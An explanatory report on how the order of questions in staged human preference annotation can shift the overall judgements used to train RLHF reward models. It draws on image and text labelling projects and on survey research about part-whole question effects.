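# Order and anchoring effects in staged human preference annotation

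## What staged annotation is and why the order of questions matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good result, as with the tone of a reply or the look of a picture. Raters compare outputs and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their answers, and developers use its predictions to train the system. In many labelling tasks, raters answer more than one question. For example, a rater comparing two images may first score each for its looks and its fit to the request, then say which is better overall. The earlier answers may change the last one, which is usually the one used to train the reward model.

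### From a preference label to a trained system

Suppose a client asks an image generator for a poster for a jazz concert on 14 June, in two colours, with the venue's address at the bottom. The generator makes two posters. Poster A has beautiful lettering and a striking composition, but it uses five colours and leaves out the address. Poster B is plain and meets every point of the brief. A rater picks one. That pick, stored with the brief and the two posters, is a preference label. It records a relative judgement. As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the chosen output need not be good or correct, only better than the alternative.

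*PosterReward*, presented in 2026, is a reward model for generated posters that was trained on 70,000 poster preferences. Its developers built it because existing reward models scored images mainly on overall beauty and did not account for typography and layout. They took the preference labels from agreement among several AI models, whereas this report concerns labels from human raters.

Raters can often say how strongly they prefer one output to the other. One common scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while Anthropic's early work used eight points and allowed no tie. Developers usually discard most of this detail before training and keep only which output won. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes how the team behind Llama 2, a language model from Meta, added a term to the training formula to widen the gap between the outputs' scores when raters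 had a strong preference. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing returns.

The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each response, though a reward model for posters must also take in images. The standard way of connecting scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the rule becomes:

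P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as 103 and 102. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, one of several possible models that happened to work in early RLHF and stayed in use.

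Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labels. For each pair, the program computes a penalty:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores poster B one point above poster A. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 0.31. If the rater chose A, it is about 1.31, and the next adjustment raises A's score relative to B's. The program does this for the whole dataset, usually in a single pass, because further passes tend to fit the quirks of the particular examples. The formula uses only the two scores and the rater's choice, so it doesn't account for the questions the rater answered beforehand.

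The last step is the reinforcement learning. As Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets it out, the system produces responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, the program looks for the version of the system, π, that maximises

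J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the system's response, and E is the average over many of them. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the system has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a system trained without it to maximize the reward model's scores will eventually exploit that model's mistakes.

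RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. In mathematics and code, developers can often check answers with a program and reward the correct ones, so preference labels are left for what no program can check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe for a language model, includes an RLHF stage for this purpose, aimed at making final answers concise, helpful and harmless. Its developers took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known collection of human preferences, but for reinforcement learning they took every score from a publicly available reward model instead of using the collection's labels. They warn that these scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Any judgements used to build that reward model therefore influence the resulting language model, although its developers did not ask the questions that produced them.

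### Several questions about one output

Staged annotation is a labelling task in which a rater answers several questions about the same output in a fixed sequence. A sub-dimension rating is a score for one aspect of an output, such as aesthetics, accuracy or instruction following. An overall judgement is a score for the whole output, or a choice between outputs, on helpfulness, harmlessness or general quality. In the poster task, the rater might first give A and B sub-dimension ratings from 1 to 7 for looks, then do the same for fit to the brief, and finally make an overall judgement by choosing the better poster.

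According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information, although some projects build the comparisons from ratings by pairing the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In either case, the sub-dimension ratings can help developers find out why one poster won. Developers can safely treat these ratings as an extra only if collecting them does not change the overall judgement.

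The two basic orders are parts-first, where raters score the sub-dimensions before giving an overall judgement, and whole-first, where they score them afterwards. Real annotation projects do use the parts-first order. A comparison also needs an overall-only group, whose raters give the overall judgement and never see the sub-dimensions. Whole-first raters cannot fully replace this group because only their first judgement comes before they have seen the sub-dimension questions. By the second pair of posters, they know that questions about looks and fit to the brief will follow, and they may already be judging with those questions in mind.

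Contamination is the difference that earlier ratings make to the overall judgement. Suppose 60 of 100 raters who give only an overall judgement choose the prettier poster A, compared with 45 of 100 who rate the parts first. If raters were randomly assigned to the two groups, the best estimate of the contamination is minus 15 percentage points for poster A, subject to sampling error. When the overall judgement is a score, contamination is the parts-first group's average score minus the overall-only group's.

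Contamination can make a label better or worse. A rater who has just checked each poster against the brief may notice the missing address, which the lettering had hidden, and choose better as a result. But a rater who has just answered two questions may consider only those two aspects and forget that nobody could read poster B from across a street. Deciding which rater gave the better label requires a further standard, such as what the client would have wanted.

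The overall-only group does not reveal a true preference that the other raters have lost, either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF ordinarily assumes that each rater already has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They doubt the first two assumptions for many value-laden or unfamiliar judgements, where decades of behavioural research suggests that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They accept that a comparison between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably rests on something stable. The two posters are closer to the doubtful case, because each is better on one count and the rater has to decide how much each count matters. The questions asked a moment earlier could affect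 that decision.

### Question order, item order, position and instructions

Question order is easy to confuse with three other features of a labelling task, all of which can also change the labels.

| Feature | What varies | In the poster task |
|---|---|---|
| Question order | The sequence of questions about one output or pair | The questions on looks and fit come before the overall choice, or after it |
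| Item order | The sequence in which different outputs or pairs appear | The jazz posters follow a run of superb posters, or a run of ugly ones |
| Position | The place of each response on the screen | Poster A stands on the left, or on the right |
| Instructions | What the rater reads about how to judge | The guidelines tell raters to put the brief before beauty, or leave the matter open |

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) suggest that one very hateful post could make the posts after it look milder to raters, and that raters may also become more skilled or more bored over a session. They propose shuffling the items separately for each rater. This doesn't remove order effects, but it prevents any single sequence from affecting all raters in the same way. Similarly, if each poster appears on the left in half of its showings,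 any general preference for the left side cancels out across the dataset.

Shuffling the posters and swapping their sides at random does not change the order of the questions, so every rater still scores looks and fit before making each choice. If the scoring shifts choices in a consistent direction, collecting more labels the same way will not average the shift away.

Instructions differ from all of these because they are supposed to change the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged paths through a game-like task. The researchers taught one group that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far, and another group that it was the one with the highest possible final score. Two people taught different rules can give opposite labels to the same pair while both following their instructions.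 Afterwards, the subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.2 for the rule about the score so far and 6.3 for the rule about the final score, so a rater can apply a standard faithfully while agreeing with it only some of the time.

These features matter to a study of question order mainly when their effects could be confused with the effect of order. Guidelines that list looks and fit to the brief may lead raters to consider both aspects before they see any question, so even the overall-only group may judge partly as if it had been given a parts-first task. Position can interfere too. If raters always score the left-hand poster first, they always examine the right-hand one last before choosing. A fair comparison of question orders uses the same guidelines and posters in every group and randomizes which poster appears on each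 side.

### Preference labelling as a kind of survey

Researchers who design opinion polls have worried about question order for far longer than AI developers have, and several of them now argue that preference labelling belongs to their field. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. They call it survey research because it elicits, filters and combines human judgements, and content moderation (deciding what may appear on a platform) because the result determines which behaviours a system will permit or suppress. They base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They argue that the resulting preferences are much less free than the word "preference" implies,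 since developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain.

According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, current RLHF projects fall short as surveys in four respects: construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation. Construct validity is how well a question measures what it is meant to measure. Population definition specifies whose views the answers are supposed to represent; for the posters, these might be the views of clients, designers or passers-by. Aggregation is the method of combining answers from raters who disagree, and interpretation is the step from the combined numbers to a claim about what people value.

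Question order matters most directly for construct validity, which in survey research means that a question measures the intended construct. *AAPOR short course 2026*, a set of teaching slides that translates survey concepts into labelling terms, describes the equivalent check as whether the label reflects the concept. A label can fail this check even when raters answer only one question. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and that each of them can be perfectly consistent. When raters answer several questions, the earlier ones may also change what a later one measures, so "which poster is better overall?" may measure something different after two questions about looks and fit than it does alone.

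Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with surveys has limits. A survey puts many different questions to each person, whereas a labelling task repeats much the same question over hundreds of items. Staged annotation narrows this difference, since each output comes with a short questionnaire. Surveys also mostly ask people about themselves, while labelling asks them about an object. Pollsters want to estimate a share of the population, while developers want patterns that will predict labels for new outputs. Choosing the better of two posters, like answering most questions in RLHF, means giving an opinion. Eckman and colleagues consider opinion questions especially open to influence from their context, because people often form the opinion only when asked.

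Polling firms that join the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, launched in 2014, agree to disclose the wording and order of their questions. AI developers have no comparable practice. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that labs don't normally publish their detailed instructions for raters, though OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were an early exception. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

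## In what order annotation projects ask their questions

Research papers on preference data often describe the rating task, and some reproduce the form that raters filled in. A task that asks about both the parts and the whole can be parts-first, whole-first, same-page or separate-rater. A same-page task shows both kinds of question together, so a rater can read ahead or answer in either order. In a separate-rater task, one group would score the jazz posters for looks and fit to the brief while another group chose the better poster, so nobody's scores could influence their own choice.

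### ImageReward: scores first, then a ranking that must match

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined these designs in three stages to collect ratings for ImageReward, a reward model for AI-generated images. Raters first read the prompt, the text used to generate the images, and chose a category for it, such as people or animals. They also ticked boxes if the prompt was unclear or contained sexual, violent or defamatory content.

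Next, the rater scored each image on three seven-point scales: alignment (how well the image matched the prompt), fidelity (whether things looked as they should, such as a unicorn having only one horn) and overall satisfaction. Further checkboxes recorded faults such as malformed bodies, blur and violent content. Finally, the rater ranked all the images made from that prompt, usually four to nine, by dragging them into five slots. A slot could hold two images if the rater thought them equally good.

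Xu and colleagues' summary of the procedure lists overall satisfaction after alignment and fidelity, but the form in the raters' own document puts the overall rating first. If raters followed the form, they judged the images as wholes twice, once before scoring alignment and fidelity and again when they ranked the images after all the scoring. The reward model was trained on the ranking.

Comparing those two judgements would not show how much the part scores mattered because, according to their document, raters could not submit a ranking that was inconsistent with the scores they had already given. Suppose a rater gives poster A a 6 and poster B a 5, then sees them side by side and notices that A lacks the address. The rater now prefers B but cannot submit that ranking while the scores favour A. The earlier scores therefore constrain the label by rule, in addition to any psychological influence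 they may have. The ranking can still add information where scores are tied, which must happen at least once when a rater scores nine images on a seven-point scale.

The document also had rules for conflicts between the criteria. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outweighed alignment, but an image that matched the prompt clearly better could rank higher if it was only slightly worse on the other two. Raters were to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one that matched the prompt better. Harmlessness had no seven-point scale of its own, so raters recorded it through the checkboxes and the overall rating before applying this rule in the ranking.

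After two months, the project had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs of images. A single rater normally scored the images for each prompt and then ranked them, and inspectors checked the work. Any carry-over from scores to ranking could therefore affect the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues also built a smaller test set of 371 prompts, for which raters picked the best and worst of eight images. That task resembles an overall-only condition, but it used different prompts, so comparing it with the main dataset could not isolate the effect of scoring first.

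### HPSv2: one ranking under written priorities

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), a second image project from the same year, asked raters only to rank images, with no part scores. The project produced HPSv2, another model that predicts which images people prefer. In the training data, each group of four images had one rater. The 107,515 groups gave six pairs each, or 645,090 comparisons in all. For the test data, ten raters ranked each of 400 larger groups, which added 153,000 comparisons.

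The raters had written priorities instead of scales. They were supposed to prefer a more beautiful image with more faithful details over one that matched the prompt better, and to decide mainly by the match only when the images were similarly appealing. In one example from the guidelines, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", raters were supposed to rank an image of a cat with elf ears instead of horns above one that was blurred and badly distorted.

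The beautiful jazz poster would win under these priorities despite its missing address, so the instructions can determine the choice in a close case without any earlier rating. HPSv2's raters had also read about image quality and prompt alignment before they ranked anything, so they are not a pure overall-only group. The two datasets cannot serve as the two arms of an experiment on question order because they also differ in their conflict rules, images and prompts. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts to remove contradictory style words.

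### InstructGPT and HelpSteer2-Preference: rating text before comparing it

Text projects had already combined individual scores with a final ranking. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT includes screenshots of its rating interface. Raters scored the overall quality of one response at a time from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. ImageReward's task has much the same layout, with an overall score early on and the comparison used for training at the end.

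The chip company NVIDIA used a similar sequence for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of preferences between pairs of text responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) explains that each rater first scored both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chose the better response, rated it slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid. The labelling company Scale AI assigned each pair to three to five raters.

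Unlike most AI companies, NVIDIA published its guidelines for the comparison. They list four considerations in order of importance: instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity. Only correctness appears by name among the five scales that raters had just filled in, so instruction following, the most important consideration, had no scale of its own. The ratings and the guidelines may therefore have drawn raters' attention to different things, which is one way that asking for the ratings first could alter the final choice.

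Helpfulness scores and preferences agree closely. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference between them. When raters strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness score was usually three or four points higher.

The 0.90 correlation cannot establish either that the scores shaped the choices or that both measure one stable opinion. Suppose a rater gives response A a 4 for helpfulness and response B a 2, then says that A is better. The rater may have held the same view throughout, or may have started to favour B during the comparison but chosen A to stay consistent with the scores. Either way, the dataset entries are identical and the correlation rises. To tell these cases apart, NVIDIA would have needed a group of raters who gave only an overall preference for the same responses.

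The 0.90 figure also comes from filtered, averaged ratings. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of the tasks. The helpfulness scores were averages too. Averaging cancels out some of the random disagreement between raters, so the link between one person's scores and that person's choice could be weaker than 0.90.

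Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response, so raters did more than copy their scores into the comparison. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that a comparison can separate responses more finely than a five-point scale. The result does not show how raters chose when the scores differed and they had an earlier answer to stay consistent with.

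A small imbalance in the data raises the same difficulty. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They had already given the second response the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured whatever they had read last. If raters did favour what they read last, that bias could have affected the scores and carried over into the choices, or arisen separately at each step.

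### TypeScore: a parts-first study at Apple

Of these projects, *TYPESCORE* (Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple researchers, has the clearest parts-first order. It tested TypeScore, an automatic measure of how accurately an image generator reproduces requested words, such as the lettering on a mug. To check the measure against human judgements, the researchers had raters on an in-house labelling platform compare two images on the accuracy of the text, then on the match to the requested style, and then overall. The wording of the overall question also reminded raters of the parts, because it listed the text, the instruction and "aesthetic value" as things to consider together.

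Sampaio and colleagues compared six versions of their measure, TypeScore, and an older measure, CLIPScore, with the raters' answers. For each measure, the rates of agreement with the overall choices and with the choices about text were within half a percentage point of each other. Agreement with the style choices was 5 to 10 points lower. For the main version of TypeScore, the rates were 71.1% for text, 71.3% overall and 62.2% for style.

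The researchers conclude that accurate text may indicate how well a generator follows instructions in general. That may be true, and text was bound to matter in images chosen for their lettering. But raters always judged the text first. If that judgment influenced their overall choice, the same pattern would appear even if text mattered less to people who had not just been asked about it. The conclusion therefore depends partly on an order effect that the study was not designed to measure.

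### Projects from 2025 and 2026

Some recent projects avoid the problem by asking one narrow question. For LPG-Bench, a test of how well image generators handle prompts of 250 words or more, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025, *TIT-Score*) had 15 raters compare pairs of images and say which followed the prompt better, or declare a tie. They chose comparisons because they considered ratings on an absolute scale too subjective and unreliable for such long prompts. No earlier rating can influence these answers, but the answers cover only how well the images follow the prompt, so they do not establish which image is better overall.

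Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the same-page design in *Too Good to Be Real?*. They recruited 100 university students to compare AI-written answers with real ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum Reddit. For each pair, students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The questions appeared in that order, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgements. Each student judged all 400 pairs.

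When a model had written its answer without further revision, most students thought it looked more human than the other answer in only 6.7% of pairs, yet most preferred it in 60.4%. In 56.7% of these pairs, the majority thought one answer looked more human but preferred the other. Judging who wrote an answer therefore did not determine which one students preferred, but it may have shifted some preferences. A student who has just identified an answer as AI-written might be less willing to endorse it, in which case the AI answers would have won more often without the first question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that priming, where one question brings to mind ideas that affect the next answer, could have influenced the results. They randomised which answer appeared on the left but do not report randomising the order of the questions.

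A project can also calculate the overall verdict from verdicts on separate qualities. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models' answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of a particular kind of user, such as a beginner. An AI judge picks a winner or a tie on each of several qualities, including clarity and the mental effort an answer demands. If only one answer passes the problem's tests, it wins outright. Otherwise, a formula combines the verdicts, weighting each quality from 1 to 5 by its importance to that user. To check the AI judges, six graduate students compared answers on seven such qualities. The work was demanding, and each student completed only 12 comparisons in about an hour.

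When a formula combines the ratings into an overall preference, an earlier rating cannot sway the annotator's overall choice, because the annotator doesn't make one. However, the formula's weights may not match what people prefer. If a beginner's profile gives clarity a 5 and tone a 2, an answer that wins only on clarity beats one that wins only on tone, even if an actual beginner would have chosen the second. The formula also leaves out any quality that is not on its list.

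None of these projects had different raters judge the parts and the whole. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same person could give both. The published descriptions also contain no mention of a project randomising its question order or adding a comparison group that answered only the overall question.

| Project | Year | Order of questions | Question order randomised? | Overall-only group? |
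|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Overall score and yes-or-no questions for each response, then a ranking | No | None reported |
| ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues | 2023 | Questions on the prompt; overall, alignment and fidelity scores for each image; then a ranking | No | None on the same images |
| HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues | 2023 | One ranking | Does not apply | Every rater gave only a ranking, but the guidelines named two aspects |
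| HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Five scores for each response, then a preference | No | None reported |
| TypeScore, by Sampaio and colleagues | 2024 | Text, style, then overall preference | None reported | None reported |
| LPG-Bench, by Wang and colleagues | 2025 | One comparison on following the prompt | Does not apply | No overall judgement |
| Human and AI answers, by Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Human-likeness and preference on the same page | None reported | None reported |
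| Programming answers, by Itzhak and colleagues | 2026 | Separate verdicts on several qualities; a formula gives the overall winner | None reported | None reported |

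## Why answering about a part changes the answer about the whole

Survey researchers were studying the parts-first order decades before anyone trained an AI system on preferences. They usually ask a specific question, such as how happy a person's marriage is, and then a general one, such as how happy the person is with life. They call this a part-whole sequence because marriage is a part of life, just as looks are a part of a poster's overall quality. The result is called assimilation if the general answer moves towards the specific one, and contrast if it moves away.

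The early results contradicted each other. In a 1979 survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 52.4% of married people said they were "very happy" in general when that question came first. Only 38.1% said so when a question about their marriage came before it, even though well over 60% described the marriage itself as very happy. Smith found in 1982 that asking about marriage first raised general happiness. Turner reported in 1984 that people rated their general happiness higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (1987), Strack, Martin and Schwarz proposed that two processes, one involving memory and the other conversation, explain how the same kind of question could raise or lower answers.

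### What comes to mind first

A question about life in general does not specify which facts should count. According to *Mental Construal*, a later chapter on this research, people rarely review every relevant part of their lives, such as health, work, money, friends and marriage, before answering. They stop searching their memory once they have enough to answer with reasonable confidence, so whatever comes to mind most easily has a disproportionate influence.

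Psychologists call this ease of recall accessibility, and recent use increases it. To answer the marriage question, a person has to think about the marriage. Those thoughts are then among the first the person recalls when answering the general question, and the person may stop before considering health or money. The general answer is then based partly on the marriage and moves closer to the answer about the marriage.

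An earlier experiment by Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger produced this effect without asking for any ratings first, so participants could not have been repeating an earlier score. Participants wrote down three events from their present lives, either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Later, under a different pretext, the researchers asked them how happy and satisfied they were with life as a whole. Those who had listed pleasant events gave higher answers.

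A rater choosing between two jazz posters depends less on memory, because both posters are on the screen, but still has to decide which features to consider. A rater who has just scored the lettering will probably think of lettering again, and may choose before considering whether people can read the address from across a street.

Accessibility can explain why reported general happiness would rise after a question about a happy marriage, but not why it fell by 14 points in Schuman and Presser's study. Their respondents had just thought about their marriages, which most of them considered very happy, so they must have had this information in mind and left it out when judging their lives as a whole.

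### Why people leave out what they have already said

Schuman and Presser suggested that respondents "subtract" the specific topic from the general question. Strack and colleagues traced this to the rules of ordinary conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice proposed that people cooperate when they talk by following four maxims. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, summarises these as being clear, relevant and truthful, and giving as much information as the listener needs but no more. The last maxim discourages people from repeating what the listener already knows.

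Suppose a friend asks a man, "How is your wife?" and then, "And how is your family?" The man will probably take the second question to be about his children, since he has just answered for his wife. If the first question had been about his work, he would probably include his wife when answering about his family. His earlier answer changes what he takes "family" to mean.

Schwarz argues that people bring the same habits to questionnaires and rely on them even more heavily there, because they often can't find out what a question means. There is nobody to ask on a printed form, and a trained interviewer may only reply, "Whatever it means to you." Respondents therefore look for clues in the surrounding questions, assuming that the researcher chose each one for a reason. After a question about marriage, someone may take "How happy are you in general?" to mean "Apart from your marriage, how are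 things?" A happily married person is likely to give a lower answer when they leave out their marriage.

The rule against repetition matters only when people see the questions as parts of one conversation, so they are free to use the same information twice if the questions seem unrelated. Strack and colleagues therefore predicted assimilation after an apparently unrelated specific question, and contrast after one that clearly belonged with the general question.

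### The dating experiments

They tested this on 180 students at the University of Illinois, who filled in a 15-item questionnaire on "student issues". The specific question was "How happy are you with your dating?" and the general one was "How happy are you with life in general?", both on scales from 1 to 11. One group answered the general question first. A second group answered the dating question at the bottom of one page and the general question at the top of the next, so that the two would not seem connected. A third group answered in the same order as the second, but first read an introduction that named happiness with dating and happiness with life in general as two areas of life that might matter for well-being.

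The researchers compared the correlation between the two answers in each group. A correlation of 0 means the answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect positive one. The correlation was 0.16 when the general question came first, 0.55 when the dating question came first on a separate page, and 0.26 with the joint introduction.

Some students might have ticked the same number twice because both questions used the same scale. Strack and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with another 180 students, replacing the dating question with one about how many dates the student went on in a month. The correlations were −0.12 with the general question first, 0.66 with the dating question first and 0.15 with the joint introduction. Both sets of figures are cited as the results of "the dating study", but 0.16, 0.55 and 0.26 come from the first experiment, which asked about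 happiness with dating rather than its frequency.

In both experiments, the joint introduction lowered the correlation to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from that of the general-first group. The working paper calls this a contrast effect, though it is not contrast in the strict sense. *Priming and communication*, the version that Strack and colleagues published in 1988, says more cautiously that a shared context "attenuates the assimilation effect". The experiments therefore support the idea that people set aside an earlier topic when the questions seem connected, but they do not reproduce the fall in happiness that Schuman and Presser observed.

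The average answers did not change significantly in either experiment, although the correlations changed a great deal. Students who were happy with their dating probably moved up and unhappy ones down, so the average stayed the same. Schuman and Presser's respondents mostly had happy marriages, so leaving marriage out would move most of them in the same direction. Similarly, if nearly everyone admires poster A's lettering, asking about looks first can shift the percentage who choose it. If raters are divided about the lettering, the question may change many individual choices without changing the percentage, and contamination measured as a difference in averages or percentages would then be close to zero.

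In a third experiment, Strack and colleagues asked 40 students in Mannheim how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives, two questions with nearly the same meaning. The answers correlated at 0.91 when the questions had no introduction, and at 0.59 when an introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being. Each group had only 20 students, so neither figure is precise. The result fits the idea that people who see two similar questions together look for a difference between them.

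Some labelling tasks also ask about two qualities that mean nearly the same thing. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored helpfulness before choosing the better response. If having already rated helpfulness led them to take "better" to mean something other than "more helpful", their preferences would measure a narrower quality than if they had been asked only for a preference. Helpfulness scores and preferences are highly correlated in that dataset, which suggests that most raters did not separate the two sharply.

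### One specific question or several

The poster task asks about both looks and fit to the brief, and other tasks ask about five or more qualities. Schwarz, Strack and Mai extended the theory to cover lists of questions like these in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, a 1990 working paper published as an article in 1991.

In their experiment, the specific question was about satisfaction with a relationship and the general one was about satisfaction with "life-as-a-whole". For the basic comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people to one of the two orders. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first, the same pattern as in the dating experiments.

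The theory makes different predictions for three situations. If one specific question comes before the general one and seems unrelated to it, people use the same information to answer both, and the answers assimilate. If the two questions seem to belong together, people avoid repeating themselves, which may produce contrast under some conditions. If several specific questions come first, people take the general question as a request to sum up, so the answers assimilate even in a shared context that would produce contrast after a single specific question. Schwarz and colleagues report that their experiment supported the theory.

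A conversation between a client and a designer illustrates the reason for the third prediction. If the client asks about a poster's lettering and then asks, "And how is the poster?", they may want to hear about everything else. But if they ask about the lettering, the colours, the layout and the fit to the brief, and then ask, "So how is the poster overall?", they want a verdict that takes those answers into account, because the designer would have little to say after leaving out everything already mentioned.

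Each part also has less influence when the overall answer is a summary, because several earlier questions make several topics prominent instead of one, and the overall answer reflects all of them.

### The inclusion/exclusion model

In *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, Schwarz and Bless (1991) turn these ideas into a general account of judgement. They propose that a person evaluating something forms a temporary mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with, both built partly from whatever comes to mind at that moment. An earlier question can therefore affect a later judgement in three ways.

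- **Inclusion.** The information becomes part of the picture, and the judgement moves towards it. A rater who has just admired the lettering counts it in the poster's favour.
- **Subtraction.** The person leaves the information out of the picture, and the judgement moves away from it. The rater judges what remains of the poster once the lettering is set aside.
- **Comparison.** The person leaves the information out of the picture and uses it as the standard instead. The rater now measures posters against that superb lettering, and they all look worse.

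According to Schwarz and Bless, people include information by default and exclude it only when something about the task prompts them to. A joint introduction is one such prompt, and an explicit instruction to consider everything except looks would presumably be another.

They tested the model with a politician whose status was ambiguous. Richard von Weizsäcker, then president of Germany, was widely respected and had belonged to the Christian Democratic Party for decades, but as president had to stay out of party politics. Some participants answered a question about which party he belonged to. Others answered one about which office set him apart from party politics, and a third group answered neither. Everyone then rated the politicians of one party on a scale from 1 to 11, with about 20 people for each combination of question and party.

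| Earlier question about von Weizsäcker | Average rating of Christian Democrats | Average rating of Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Which party he belonged to | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Which office set him apart from party politics | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Both questions brought the admired von Weizsäcker to mind, but one raised the Christian Democrats' rating by 1.3 points and the other lowered it by 1.8. If participants had used him as a standard for politicians in general, they should have rated the Social Democrats lower too. Those ratings barely moved, so Schwarz and Bless conclude that participants had subtracted him from their picture of the Christian Democrats. The first row serves as an overall-only group. Without it, the experiment would have shown that the two questions led to different ratings, but not that one raised the rating and the other lowered it.

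The model also specifies when the effects should be large. Simple averaging shows why, although people need not literally average. Suppose a rater has n things in mind about a poster, with an average score of m, and an earlier question adds one more, with a score of s. The new average differs from the old one by:

change = (s − m) / (n + 1)

If two considerations average 4 and the rater adds a 7 for looks, the overall score rises from 4 to 5. If five considerations average 4, the same 7 raises it only to 4.5. Leaving looks out again reverses the change. Two of Schwarz and Bless's predictions follow from this arithmetic. Information has no visible effect unless it is more extreme than the other considerations, and its effect shrinks as the number of considerations grows. They expect the second prediction to hold for inclusion and subtraction but not for comparison, because a standard's influence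 does not depend on how much else the rater knows about the poster.

### What the theory predicts for one rating and for five

Suppose poster A scores 7 for looks and averages 4 on everything else, while poster B scores 3 for looks and averages 5 on everything else. A rater who considers looks and two other qualities gives A an average of 5 and B about 4.3, and chooses A. A rater who ignores looks compares 4 with 5 and chooses B. Among raters who give only an overall judgement, some will think of looks and some won't, so the choices will be mixed.

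Now suppose every rater first scores both posters for looks alone. If raters treat the overall question as separate from that one, nearly all of them will have looks in mind when they answer it, and A's share of the choices should rise. If they think it asks about everything except looks, many will set looks aside, and A's share should fall. With one sub-dimension, the theory therefore predicts an effect, but its direction depends on how raters understand the form.

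Strack and colleagues expect contrast to be more likely when questions are adjacent, share an introduction or use the same response format, and less likely when unrelated questions separate them or the format changes. A typical annotation screen groups its questions under one heading, which favours contrast. Moving from seven-point scores to a choice between two outputs changes the format, which favours assimilation.

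The direction of the effect is easier to predict with five sub-dimensions. Raters will probably treat the overall question as a request to sum up, so their overall judgement will probably move towards the ratings they have just given, with no single rating dominating. If they score looks and four other qualities, with the same averages as before, both posters come out at 4.6, and A's beauty no longer decides which poster they prefer.

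A long list can also lead raters to underweight any quality missing from it, because they have just considered five others. If no question covers legibility at a distance, a rater who thinks of it anyway may give it a sixth of the weight, and one who simply sums up the five answers gives it none. The overall judgement would then add little to what developers could calculate from the sub-dimension ratings, and it would miss whatever the list left out.

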